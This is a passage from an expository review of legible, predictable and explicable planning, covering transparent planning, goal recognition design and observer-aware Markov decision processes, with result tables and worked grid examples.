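Once the robot has built ASH, its only available action is to take A off again. MacNally and colleagues describe two ways for it to continue. If it assumes the observer has understood, it can switch to building BASH properly. If it assumes the observer is still unsure, it can repeatedly put A back on S and take it off again. They compare this repetition to the adult who keeps knocking into the cupboard. In their words, the planner uses actions as "the vocabulary for describing its intentions rather than for their true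 effects".

Similar loops appear with a different planning method. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) uses an existing planner to generate up to 200 plans that all reach the true goal, then selects the plan that keeps the observer's posterior closest to the truth on average over its steps. The most legible plans still contained loops, and without a penalty on length they were about six times as long as the shortest plans in block stacking and three times as long in parcel delivery. Because every plan had to end at the goal, these loops delayed the actor but could not make it abandon its task. Transparent planning does not guarantee that the actor will complete its task.

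### How the planner did against simulated observers

MacNally and colleagues compared their planner, IGC (implicit goal communication), with LAMA, a planner that looks for good plans quickly without considering observers. LAMA won the track for such planners at the 2008 International Planning Competition. They wanted to test whether an ordinary planner would reveal its goal early enough simply by pursuing it.

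They used 184 problems from nine domains. Two are grids, one with obstacles and one without. A third is a simplified version of the board game Ticket to Ride, in which a player must draw enough pieces of a colour to connect two places. The others are block stacking, parcel delivery (Logistics), planetary rovers, kitchen tasks, activities on a campus, and attacks on computer networks (Intrusion Detection).

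In each run, a simulated observer started with equal probabilities for all the goals and updated them after every action until the true goal led by the required margin. The result was the number of actions this took. Each problem was run with three observers, one using the soft rule, one the strict rule and one the landmark rule. IGC always planned for an observer using the soft rule, with β set to 1.

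The table gives the average ratio of IGC's number of actions to LAMA's. A ratio below 1 means that IGC conveyed its goal sooner.

| Domain | Problems | Soft rule | Strict rule | Landmark rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Grid | 21 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Grid with obstacles | 24 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Ticket to Ride | 21 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Campus | 16 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.34 |
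| Intrusion Detection | 23 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.92 |
| Logistics | 20 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Kitchen | 18 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.76 |
| Rovers | 18 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.78 |

With the two observers who reason about costs, IGC conveyed its goal sooner than LAMA on average in every domain. The ratios range from 0.44 to 0.85 for the soft rule and from 0.37 to 0.83 for the strict rule. With the soft-rule observer, IGC was quicker in 141 of the 184 problems, LAMA was quicker in one, and the rest were ties. When IGC was quicker, it saved one to five actions on average, depending on the domain.

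In the soft-rule column, the observer follows the same rule that IGC plans for, so good results there show that the search and the rough cost estimates work, but are little evidence of how IGC would perform with other observers. The strict-rule column is a somewhat harder test, because a detour meant as a signal can make the observer rule out the true goal. This probably explains why IGC was quicker in 22 of the 23 block-stacking problems with the soft rule but only 14 with the strict rule. The two columns are identical on the grids, as one would expect if the planner could signal there without wasting any steps.

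The advantage disappears with the landmark-rule observer. The ratios range from 0.96 to 1.92. LAMA was quicker in 56 problems, IGC was quicker in 30, and the other 98 were ties. MacNally and colleagues attribute this to the loops. An actor that keeps stacking and unstacking blocks delays the landmark actions that this observer credits. LAMA searches for plans partly by counting the landmarks it has yet to achieve, so its ordinary behaviour suits this observer well.

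The effect is strongest where landmarks are plentiful. The kitchen, campus and intrusion problems come from plan libraries with few ways to reach each goal, so nearly every useful action is a landmark. In these domains, IGC needed from a third more actions than LAMA to nearly twice as many. The open grid has hardly any landmarks, and the ratio between the two planners there is exactly 1, with neither quicker on any problem.

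Collecting landmarks does not seem to be a good strategy for every observer. The other two columns show that LAMA, which collects them, was slower to convince the observers who reason about costs. MacNally and colleagues conclude that IGC is overfitted to cost-based observers. A planner that used the landmark rule in its own model of the observer might do better with the landmark observer, but they did not build one.

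The observers in these tests were all programs, not people. The simulation stopped once the observer had identified the goal, so the results don't count the actions the actor still needed to reach it. For a robot that has just built ASH on top of B, the total number of actions could be considerably higher than LAMA's.

### Why signal by action at all

A robot could also state its goal by saying "BASH". MacNally and colleagues argue for communicating through action instead, starting from the premise that team members need to know one another's intentions. They point out that speech requires a shared protocol and that many robots talking at once would be noisy. The robot would also have to reduce its internal state to something a person can understand, which varies with training, language and culture. They conclude that communicating through action will be useful where other channels are impractical,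 but do not claim that it is better in general.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that both sides agree on what natural behaviour looks like, and their own planner raises doubts about that premise. Its simulated observer shares the actor's whole action model and list of candidate goals. A person and a robot that shared this much could probably also agree on a word for each goal. The premise is more plausible in the corridor, where everyone already knows how people walk and there are only two sides to pass on.

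Looping also makes the planner's behaviour unnatural. Nobody builds a word by taking a block off and putting it back, and a person watching might conclude that the robot had broken down. The adult at the cupboard can act unnaturally without confusing the toddler because the toddler can tell that the performance is meant for them. The simulated observer is a keyhole recogniser, which does not model whether actions are meant for it.

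The argument about crowded channels also holds only in some cases. Ten robots that move legibly are easier to follow than ten that talk at once, but only if the supervisor is looking at them. The experiments assume that the observer perceives every action, which MacNally and colleagues acknowledge may not be true even in simple realistic settings.

Speech and action can also work together. Persiani and Hellström illustrate this with a rescue scenario in which a scout robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot announces its destination when the mission starts, then chooses a route well away from the other rooms so that its movements keep confirming what it said.

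## How early a goal can show, and what it costs

The rescue robot could confirm its destination by keeping away from the other rooms only because the building had a route that avoided them. In a building with one long corridor, robots with different destinations would look the same until the first turning, however they planned. Whoever controls the building can therefore also make goals easier to recognise, for example by closing a door. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) named this problem in *Goal Recognition Design*. They asked how long an agent can act in an environment before its goal becomes clear, and how to change the environment to reveal the goal as early as possible.

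Their example is an airport hall with one entrance for passengers on both domestic and international flights. Security staff want to know early which kind of flight each passenger is taking. They can put up barriers but do not want to make anyone walk further. The hall has the same layout as the grid with doors L and R.

Goal recognition starts from an observed sequence of actions, whereas goal recognition design happens before anyone has acted, so it has to cover every plan an agent might follow. Keren and colleagues assume that agents choose their plans without regard to the observer, which is called a keyhole setting.

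### Worst-case distinctiveness

Keren and colleagues call a sequence of actions non-distinctive if it is the beginning of an optimal plan for at least two candidate goals. The worst-case distinctiveness of an environment, or wcd, is the length of its longest non-distinctive sequence:

```
wcd = max |π|   over all non-distinctive sequences π
```

On the grid, the only non-distinctive sequences consist entirely of up moves, and the longest has four. The wcd is therefore 4, so any agent that wastes no steps reveals its door by the fifth move, and may well do so sooner. If the wcd is 0, the first move always reveals the goal.

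The definition uses the strict rule, so it needs no priors and no β, but its guarantee does not hold for observers who use the soft rule. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) point out in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* that under the soft rule a sequence can single out a goal early on and become ambiguous later. The most probable goal can also change under the soft rule. In the grid with a third door M straight ahead, it changes from M to L if the agent walks up and then turns left. Under the strict rule, a goal that the observer has eliminated stays eliminated.

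This stability makes the wcd easier to compute. Every optimal plan consists of an ambiguous stretch, which may be empty, followed by a stretch that fits only one goal, so a program only has to find the latest point at which optimal plans for different goals can diverge. A simple method extends sequences one action at a time and drops each one as soon as it fits only one goal, but it calls a planner repeatedly for every sequence it examines.

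Keren and colleagues' latest-split method solves one planning problem for each pair of goals. Two imaginary agents, one for each goal, begin at the start, and an ordinary optimal planner finds the plan that gets both to their goals at the lowest total cost. The agents take every action together until the planner uses a zero-cost action called "split". After that, each agent acts alone, and they cannot join up again. If an action normally costs 1, a shared action costs the two agents 2 − ε in total, where ε is a small discount.

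The discount makes the planner keep the agents together for as long as it can. With ε at 0.1 on the grid, splitting at the start gives a total of 12, because each agent needs six moves. Going up four times together and then splitting gives the minimum total, 4 × 1.9 + 2 + 2 = 11.6. If the agents also moved left together on the fifth move, the one heading for R would have to walk back, and the total would be 13.5. The wcd is the number of actions before the split, which is four here.

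The discount must be too small to make a detour worthwhile. Keren and colleagues prove that the method is correct if ε is less than 1 divided by the second-highest optimal cost among the goals, which is 1/6 here. The discounts over the whole shared stretch then add up to less than 1, the cost of the smallest possible detour.

With more than two goals, the program solves one problem for each pair, or 190 problems for 20 goals. It takes the largest result, because any sequence that fits three goals also fits two of them. In tests on 710 problems from four domains, latest-split averaged 0.4 to 27.5 seconds, depending on the domain, while the simple method averaged 7.4 to 59.6 seconds.

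### Removing actions

Keren and colleagues reduce the wcd by removing actions from the environment, as a barrier in the hall does. They look for the smallest set of removals that brings the wcd as low as possible without changing the optimal cost of any goal.

On the grid, removing the move from (0,0) to (0,1) reduces the wcd from 4 to 0, because an optimal plan for L must then start by going left and one for R by going right. Optimal plans for both goals still take six moves, but the change removes ten of the fifteen optimal plans for L.

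An exhaustive search would try removing every action in the environment, then every pair, and so on. Keren and colleagues shorten this search by using the two plans that latest-split has already found. The wcd cannot fall while both plans remain possible, so the program only tries removing actions that appear in at least one of them. On the grid, these are the four shared up moves, two left moves and two right moves. Removing the first, second, third or fourth up move gives a wcd of 0, 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and removing any left or right move gives 3. If no single removal had brought the wcd to 0, the program would have repeated the procedure on each changed grid, leaving out any in which a goal took more moves to reach.

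They gave each problem 30 minutes:

| Domain | Finished, exhaustive search | Finished, shorter search | wcd reduced, shorter search | Average reduction, shorter search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 9% | 95% | 21% | 3.45 |
| IPC-Grid+ | 44% | 85% | 47% | 3.36 |
| Logistics | 22% | 86% | 14% | 3.46 |
| Block words | 11% | 63% | 9% | 1 |

The shorter search finished far more often. Where it reduced the wcd, it often needed very few removals, and in one grid problem a single removal took the wcd from 4 to 0. But in most problems it found no improvement, even though it usually ran to the end. Routes to different goals often share a stretch, and closing it would make at least one of the routes longer.

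The third door makes this condition much harder to meet. The only optimal plan for M goes straight up, so the first up move has to stay. To make every first move distinctive, the designer would have to stop agents bound for L or R from starting upwards, by blocking their way out of the middle column on both sides in each of the four rows above the start. That takes eight removals instead of one.

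Keren and colleagues later added a gentler kind of change, which gives an action an extra precondition instead of removing the action. For example, the designer could lock door L and leave the key at (−2,0). An agent that wants L must then walk left twice before it goes up. It still needs six moves, and the wcd is 0 even though door R and all the moves are unchanged. Extra preconditions can also force actions into a particular order.

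### Actors that waste steps

A passenger who stops to look at a shop window is no longer following an optimal plan, so the guarantee no longer covers them. Keren and colleagues first dealt with such agents in 2015, in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*. They let each agent exceed the optimal cost by up to a set budget, whether through carelessness or in a deliberate attempt to look as if it had another goal.

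With a budget of two extra steps, the wcd on the grid rises from 4 to 6. The agent can step left and back, then go up four times, reaching (0,4) after six moves with two left to get to either door within the limit of eight. (According to two passages in the 2019 paper, the budget must be at least 4 for this, which seems to overlook stepping back and forth.) Removing the first up move no longer helps, because the agent can go left, up and right to get back to the middle column. Keren and colleagues report that three barriers would reduce the wcd to 0 in their airport hall, which, unlike the grid, has walls.

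The method for computing the wcd with a budget adds a clock for each imaginary agent. Each action moves the agent's clock forward by the action's cost, and the agent has to reach its goal before its time runs out. An ordinary planner can still solve the problem, but the clocks make the problem larger.

The table gives the average wcd they found in 2019 for problems with two candidate goals each, when the observer sees every action:

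| Domain | Optimal agents | 1 extra step | 2 extra steps | 3 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 10.1 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| IPC-Grid+ | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Block words | 7.0 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Depots | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| Campus | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In grid navigation, one extra step changes nothing, because on an open grid an agent has to make up for every wasted step with another. In the last three domains, goals show almost immediately if agents are optimal, but three extra steps multiply the wcd by more than four. An observer who relied on the figure for optimal agents there would be relying mostly on the assumption that nobody dawdles. (The paper also gives logistics a wcd of 0 for optimal agents. That must be an error, since elsewhere it reports an average reduction of 1.78 for the same domain.)

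For optimal agents, up to four action removals or added preconditions reduced the wcd in 82% of the grid navigation problems, half of the campus problems and 23% of the depots problems. They never reduced it in intrusion detection, where nearly every useful action is a landmark and removing a landmark makes the goal impossible. Keren and colleagues do not report how much redesign reduces the wcd for agents that waste steps.

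Wayllace and Yeoh (2022) limit waste in a similar way in *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents*, which considers actions with random outcomes and agents that make at most a fixed number of suboptimal choices. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) criticises this line of work for allowing only a few departures from optimal behaviour. It also notes that when there are many possible changes to an environment, computing the wcd for each one takes too long.

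### Scoring a single plan

A robot in somebody else's building cannot put up barriers, so it can only choose among the plans that the building allows. The wcd is a poor guide to how well it can do. On the unchanged grid the wcd is 4, but an agent that wants L can reveal this with its first move. Persiani and Hellström therefore score individual plans and measure how much longer a more legible plan is. Their paper probably dates from about 2021. A copy on Persiani's web page gives August 2021 as the access date for the planner and test problems. Another copy gives October 2026, but neither cites anything later than 2020.

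Their likelihood depends on the ratio between two of the costs defined earlier, c(G) and c(G,O):

```
R(O,G)    = c(G) / c(G,O)
P(O | G)  ∝ exp{R(O,G) / τ}
```

The ratio is 1 if the observed actions fit an optimal plan for G, and it falls towards 0 as the actions become more wasteful. The constant τ determines how strongly the observer reacts. After one step left on the grid, the ratio is 6/6 = 1 for L and 6/8 = 0.75 for R. With τ = 0.1 and equal priors, the observer gives L a probability of 0.92.

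The legibility of a plan after i actions is the similarity between the observer's posterior at that point and complete certainty about the true goal. The score of the whole plan is a weighted average over all its prefixes, meaning its first action, its first two actions, and so on up to the complete plan:

```
score(π) = w₁·s(π₁) + w₂·s(π₂) + … + w_n·s(π_n),   with w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n = 1
```

Here π_i is the prefix with i actions and s is the similarity. Averaging over prefixes matters because nearly every plan makes its goal clear by the end. Larger weights at the start would favour plans that reveal the goal early, but Persiani and Hellström used equal weights in their experiments.

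Legibility can fall as well as rise from one prefix to the next. If the agent on the grid steps left and then right, it is back at the start. The cheapest plan that contains both moves costs 8 for either door, so the probability of L drops from 0.92 to 0.5. With this likelihood, such a drop can only follow a wasted step, because along an optimal plan the ratio for the true goal stays at 1 and the ratios for the other goals never rise.

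Such drops make it difficult to search for the best plan. A program that built plans one action at a time and kept only the most legible beginnings could throw away a plan that starts badly but ends with the best average. Persiani and Hellström say that finding the most legible plan of a given length requires an exhaustive search. They avoid this by using a diverse planner, which returns a chosen number, k, of different plans for the same goal. Theirs finds a plan, forbids it, and searches again until it has k plans.

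Their program then scores each of the k plans and returns the one with the highest value of

```
score(π) − γ·|π|
```

where |π| is the length of the plan and γ is the penalty for each action. With γ at 0, length does not matter. The program can only return one of the k plans it has been given. If the diverse planner happened to return just the ten plans for L that begin by going up, the program would never find the best ones.

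### What the observer thinks of the actor

The score depends on the observer's model of the task, which may differ from the actor's. An observer who thinks that a robot has a certain goal is using a first-order theory of mind. Persiani and Hellström say the robot needs a second-order theory of mind, which is a model of what the observer thinks about the robot.

A function T turns the actor's planning problem into the problem the observer believes the actor is solving. In the rescue scenario, T removes the obstacles that the robot's sensors have found but the commander's map does not show. The robot scores the legibility of its routes on the commander's map, because the commander will use that map to interpret its movements, but it measures their length on the real map. The most legible route crosses some of the obstacles and has a higher path cost than the shortest one.

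Persiani and Hellström assume that each of the actor's planning problems has exactly one counterpart in the observer's model, and they leave open how a robot would learn T. In their experiments, T only removes information. It deletes a random share of a plan's actions and their details, such as which block the actor picked up, to imitate an observer who misses things. The simulated observer fills in the gaps when it looks for plans that fit what is left.

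### Legibility against length

They tested the method on nine domains with ten problems each. In every problem, they picked the true goal at random from four candidates. They compared the chosen plan with an optimal one and reported two ratios, the gain in legibility and the increase in length. The table shows the results with 200 plans and an observer who misses nothing. (The caption of their own table has the two labels the wrong way round, but the formulas and the discussion make clear which is which.)

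| Domain | Gain, γ = 0 | Length, γ = 0 | Gain, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 | Gain, γ = 0.1 | Length, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Block stacking | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Satellite | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
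| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Miconic (a lift) | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaged over all domains, Persiani and Hellström's program gained legibility by making plans longer. They conclude that this was always possible, but the program gained none in intrusion detection. Redesign also failed in that domain, probably for the same reason, which is that the actor has hardly any alternative plans to choose from.

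The extra plan length needed for legibility varies a great deal. In the campus domain, plans only a tenth longer than the optimum achieved a gain of 1.32. Block stacking had a smaller gain than logistics, yet its plans were nearly twice as long relative to the optimum, because the signalling loops described earlier can repeat without limit. With γ at 0.1, the chosen plans were hardly longer than the optimal ones, and nearly all the reported gains disappeared.

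The meaning of a gain of 2.44 is less clear. Persiani and Hellström define s as a similarity and choose the plan that maximises it, but they compute it with cross-entropy, which is a distance. If the observer gives the true goal a probability p, the cross-entropy is −ln p, which falls from 0.69 when p is 0.5 to about 0.02 when p is 0.98. Maximising cross-entropy would select the most confusing plan, so they must have converted it, but they do not say how.

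Raising the length penalty γ from 0 to 0.001 left the block-stacking plans 6.24 times as long as the optimum, but the reported gain fell from 2.44 to 1.87. Because a length penalty should not make the program swap a plan for a less legible one of the same length, the reported gains probably include the penalty. The numbers would fit if Persiani and Hellström added the penalty to each plan's distance from certainty, then divided the optimal plan's total by the chosen plan's total. In that case, a gain of 2.44 without a penalty would mean that the average distance fell to about 41% of the optimal plan's. The table would also understate any gain in legibility at γ = 0.1, because an optimal plan of 15 steps would carry a penalty of 1.5, much more than a typical difference in distance.

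The gain also depends on which optimal plan the planner happens to return for comparison. On the two-door grid with τ at 0.1, the six-move plan that goes left twice and then up has an average cross-entropy of 0.03, while the six-move plan that goes up four times and then left has one of 0.48. The first plan would have a gain of about 17 compared with the second, but a gain of 1 compared with itself.

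Generating more plans gave the program more legible ones to choose from, but with diminishing returns. Averaged over the nine domains without a penalty, the legibility gain rose from 1.31 with 50 plans to 1.43 with 100 and 1.54 with 200. The chosen plans were 1.36, 1.47 and 2.09 times as long as an optimal plan, so going from 100 to 200 plans increased length much more than legibility.

In logistics, the gain fell steadily from 3.08 to 1.15 as the share of information deleted from the simulated observer's view of the plan rose from 0 to 80%. In intrusion detection, the gain rose from 1.00 to 1.17 at 60% and stayed about the same after that. Persiani and Hellström suggest that missing some actions increases the gain in domains where actions are specific to one goal, because the remaining actions still point to that goal. They did not test this explanation, and they conclude that how legibility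 will behave on real data is hard to predict.

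## Legible, predictable and explicable behaviour

Researchers call behaviour legible if it reveals an unknown goal early, predictable if it lets the observer foresee the remaining steps, and explicable if it matches what the observer expects. Someone working beside a robot may already know its goal and want predictable behaviour, so they can tell which way it will turn next. A passer-by may only want explicable behaviour, to see that nothing has gone wrong. One plan can have any of these properties without the others.

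### Reaching for a cup

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished legibility from predictability in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side. If an observer knows that the goal is the right-hand cup, she expects the arm to reach straight for it. Dragan and colleagues therefore treat a movement as more predictable the more efficient it is. If she doesn't know the goal, she can't tell from a straight reach which cup it is until the hand is close. A legible reach swings out to the right first, which takes longer but shows her early on that the left-hand cup is unlikely to be the goal.

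Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, restate the likelihood that Dragan and colleagues used for legibility:

```
P(ξ | g) = exp{−C(ξ) − C*(now, g)} / exp{−C*(start, g)}
```

Here ξ is the movement so far and C(ξ) is its cost. C*(now, g) and C*(start, g) are the lowest costs of reaching goal g from the current position and from the start. The likelihood is 1 if the movement so far is part of a lowest-cost route to g, and it falls as the extra cost grows. After one step left on the grid with two doors, the likelihood is 1 for L and e⁻² ≈ 0.14 for R, so with equal priors the observer gives L a probability of 0.88. Goal mirroring makes the same cost comparison, but only to rank the goals.

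Efficiency is a reasonable measure of predictability for a robot arm, because there is usually one best movement. On the grid, fifteen plans tie as the most efficient for reaching door L. An observer who knows that the agent wants L still can't tell which of the fifteen it will follow, so discrete plans need a different measure.

### Definitions for plans

In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti and colleagues sort the notions by what the observer knows. Explicability and predictability assume that she knows the goal, while legibility assumes that she has a list of possible goals. Sreedharan and colleagues turn the definitions into scores:

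- The explicability of a plan is higher the closer the plan is to the nearest plan that the observer expects. The distance can be a difference in cost or in the actions used.
- The predictability of the opening of a plan is proportional to 1 divided by the number of ways in which the observer thinks the plan could continue to the goal.
- The legibility of a plan is proportional to 1 divided by the observer's remaining ambiguity, which can simply be the number of goals that still fit.

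The grid shows how far predictability and legibility can diverge. This table assumes an observer who considers only the shortest plans:

| Moves seen | Doors that still fit | Ways to continue to L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 15 |
| One left | 1 | 5 |
| Two left | 1 | 1 |
| One up | 2 | 10 |
| Four up | 2 | 1 |

One step left reveals the goal but leaves five possible routes. Four steps up do not reveal it, but an observer who knew that the goal was L could then predict every remaining move. All the moves in the table belong to shortest plans, so they are equally explicable.

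Explicability becomes interesting when the observer's model of the task differs from the actor's. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids the direct route because its protruding arm might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm sees a pointless detour. The robot can take the direct route anyway, if that is safe, or explain the detour. Sreedharan and colleagues describe these options as following the observer's model and changing it. Explicable and predictable behaviour follows the observer's existing model, while legible behaviour gives her new information about the actor.

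Chakraborti and colleagues equate legibility with transparency, and they are right about what the actor conveys. But their definition of a legible opening requires only that the actor could still complete its task, so it does not distinguish the 2018 planner, which may never finish, from one that chooses only among complete plans.

### A corridor with two offices

Suppose a robot is heading down a corridor ten steps long to one of two offices that face each other at the far end. An observer can predict its first ten steps but can only guess the eleventh.

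By the definition above, the robot is perfectly predictable, because there is exactly one way to continue to either office. It is also as illegible as possible, and it can't change this because it has no other route. An observer who doesn't know the goal is left with two possible endings instead of one. The definition of predictability excludes this case by assuming a known goal, and Chakraborti and colleagues knew of no work that had considered ambiguity over goals and plans together.

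Predictability also doesn't measure how the actor got to where it is. Some planners optimise how well an observer can foresee the rest of a plan after its first few steps, so those steps can be arbitrary. An agent bound for L could wander below the start row and come up in L's column. From there it has a single shortest route, so the rest is easy to foresee, but an observer would have found the wandering strange. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) gives an example of an office robot whose first five steps are highly predictable in this sense but neither explicable nor legible.

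### Observer-aware decision processes

Treating the three notions as rewards makes it possible to use the same planner for all of them. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity*, start from a Markov decision process, a planning problem in which actions have chance outcomes and bring rewards. They make the reward depend on what the observer believes. An observer-aware Markov decision process is a tuple:

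```
M = ⟨S, A, T, γ, ι, Θ, B, R⟩
```

- S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and ι is the start state.
- T gives the probability of each next state after an action.
- γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.
- Θ is a set of types. A type is something about the actor that the observer doesn't know, such as its goal or whether it can lift a certain block.
- B gives the belief over Θ that the actor assumes the observer holds after any history of states and actions.
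- R gives the reward for taking an action in a state while the observer holds a certain belief.

B can be any rule, including the soft rule of Ramírez and Geffner. Miura and Zilberstein mostly use one from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), who found that people's judgements of an agent's goal correlate well with it:

```
new b(θ)  ∝  T(s, a, s′ | θ) · π(a | s, θ) · b(θ)
π(a | s, θ)  ∝  exp{β · Q*(s, a | θ)}
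```

The second line is the action-selection rule from Ramírez and Geffner's POMDP method, except that Q* is an expected total reward instead of an expected cost.

Miura and Zilberstein point out that their model is not a POMDP, although MacNally and colleagues used that name for a similar formulation. The belief is the observer's, and the actor calculates it from its own actions.

For legible behaviour, the reward can be minus the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal, as in transparent planning. For explicable behaviour, Miura and Zilberstein follow Sreedharan and colleagues in adding an extra type, θ₀, that represents an agent acting at random. The reward is −b(θ₀), so the actor tries not to look random.

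Predictability fits the model less well. If it means efficiency, as in the work on robot arms, the ordinary task reward is enough and the observer's belief plays no part. If it means that the observer can foresee the remaining steps, the model needs one type for every possible trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length.

Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, use a simpler version of predictability from their earlier work. At each step the observer bets on the action she thinks most likely, choosing at random if several tie. The reward is minus the probability that she loses the bet.

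Two shortest plans for door L illustrate how the rewards differ. Each figure is the total reward over six moves, with β = 1 and no discounting. The observer starts with equal priors for the two doors when we measure legibility, and with equal priors for the two doors and the random agent when we measure explicability. For predictability, she knows the goal is L. A total closer to 0 is better.

| Plan | Legibility | Predictability | Explicability |
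|---|---|---|---|
| Left twice, then up four times | −0.23 | −1.00 | −0.73 |
| Up four times, then left twice | −3.02 | −2.00 | −0.54 |

The left-first plan is more legible. It is also more predictable, because the observer has to guess between equally good left and up moves only twice, compared with four times under the up-first plan. But the up-first plan is more explicable. A step up makes sense whichever door the agent wants, which makes the plan less legible but is also evidence against random behaviour, so the probability of θ₀ falls from 0.33 to 0.22. A step left is unlikely for an agent that wants R, and the probability of θ₀ stays at 0.33.

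Miura and Zilberstein found a sharper conflict in a maze with two goals, A and B. Their legible agent detoured south to show that it was not going to B. With equal priors, its first step south would raise the probability of A only from 0.5 to about 0.6. Because the step led away from both goals, it also made the agent look more random, so the legible plan would surprise an observer. When they added the two rewards together, the agent took a smaller detour.

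Explicability also limited the behaviour of an agent rewarded for showing that it could lift an awkward block. With that reward alone, the agent could keep picking the block up indefinitely.

### A goal that is not on the list

Chakraborti and colleagues allow the observer's list of goals to omit the true one, as long as the actor's goal corresponds to something on the list. An agent that wants to paint the frame of door L can walk there legibly, and the observer will be confident about its goal and only slightly wrong. Predictable and explicable behaviour are also possible when the observer has the wrong goal in mind, because the actor may do what the observer expects while pursuing something else.

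The random type, θ₀, lets the observer notice when her list fails to explain the agent's behaviour. In the earlier example of an agent that walked down, away from both doors, the soft rule still gave each door a probability of 0.5 after four steps. If the observer includes θ₀ and starts with equal priors, the probability of θ₀ rises to 0.99. Sreedharan and colleagues say this type represents behaviour that none of the observer's explicit models can explain, so a high probability need not mean that the agent is acting at random.

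The warning fails if the unlisted goal lies in the same direction as the listed ones. Suppose the agent wants a third door straight ahead at (0,4), which the observer doesn't know about. After four steps up it has arrived, but the probability of θ₀ has dropped to 0.05, so the observer is 95% sure that it wants L or R. High explicability means only that some listed goal, true or not, explains the behaviour, whereas high legibility requires the observer to believe in the true goal.

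### How hard the problem is

An ordinary Markov decision process can be solved in polynomial time because the best action depends only on the current state. When an observer is watching the agent, the best action also depends on her belief, which depends on the route the agent has taken.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for an observer who updates her belief by Bayes' rule. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them. It remains NP-hard if the environment is deterministic, as on the grid, or if the actor must always choose in the same way in the same state. The interactive POMDP, a more general model than the observer-aware process, is harder still. In it, the actor also reasons about how the observer will respond.

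In practice, planners accept approximate solutions. Miura and Zilberstein used a standard sampling method that does not guarantee the quality of its solutions. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) provides methods with theoretical guarantees. One of these methods performed about as well as the existing approach when stopped early.

### Mazes with hidden cells

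Lepers and colleagues extend the model to an observer who sees only part of what happens. They add a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after each action. They also replace the fixed type with a target variable that can change at every step, such as the actor's next action. The actor still sees everything, including what the observer sees. The problem remains PSPACE-complete.

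Tests of the model used small mazes in which the observer could see the agent only in certain cells. The maze for legibility and explicability had three possible goals and one row of visible cells. The planner had up to an hour per problem. The table compares the planner's agent with one that takes a shortest path and with the noisy agent the observer assumes it is watching. Each row of the table has its own reward, so figures are comparable only within a row.

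| Task | Observer-aware agent | Shortest-path agent | Noisy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | −7.59 |
| Legibility, observer misses half of visible moments | −3.02 | −3.26 | −4.32 |
| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 | −3.09 |
| Predictability of actions | −1.61 | −3.41 | −6.30 |
| Predictability of positions | −2.46 | −8.40 | −10.99 |

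Lepers and colleagues emphasise the gain over the noisy agent, but that agent is a weak baseline. Its penalty for a wasted move is so small that it wanders as much as an agent with β = 1 would on the two-door grid. Compared with the shortest-path agent, the gains in legibility are modest and the gains in predictability are much larger. The legible agent's path cost was 0.15 instead of 0.13 for the left goal, and 0.18 instead of 0.11 for the middle one.

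The agents behaved differently in the same maze. The legible agent heading for the left goal went to the leftmost visible cell and returned to it several times before moving out of sight. In a smaller maze, where little of the route remained after the visible row, it didn't make these repeat visits. There it also avoided a cell where the observer would have expected to see it if its goal were the middle one, so its absence was evidence against that goal. The explicable agent went straight to a visible cell consistent with all three goals, then took the shortest route to its own goal. When the observer had only a 50% chance of noticing the agent in a visible cell, the legible agent chose a longer route with more visible cells.

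In the predictability experiment, with no penalty for moving, the agent went into a hidden corridor and chose "down" forever, never reaching its goal. The observer thought it was probably in another corridor where going down made sense, so she predicted every action correctly. Adding a small penalty per move solved this, as did using a smaller maze without an open room to cross.

### Legible leaders

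Most of this work measures what an observer believes. Faria and colleagues instead measured whether a team finishes sooner if one member acts legibly. Each team had a leader that knew the order of the objectives and a follower that did not. The follower was a program that used Bayesian inference to work out the next objective from the leader's movements, then acted efficiently. The leader acted either efficiently or legibly. When it acted legibly, its reward was the probability of its current objective given only its current position and action.

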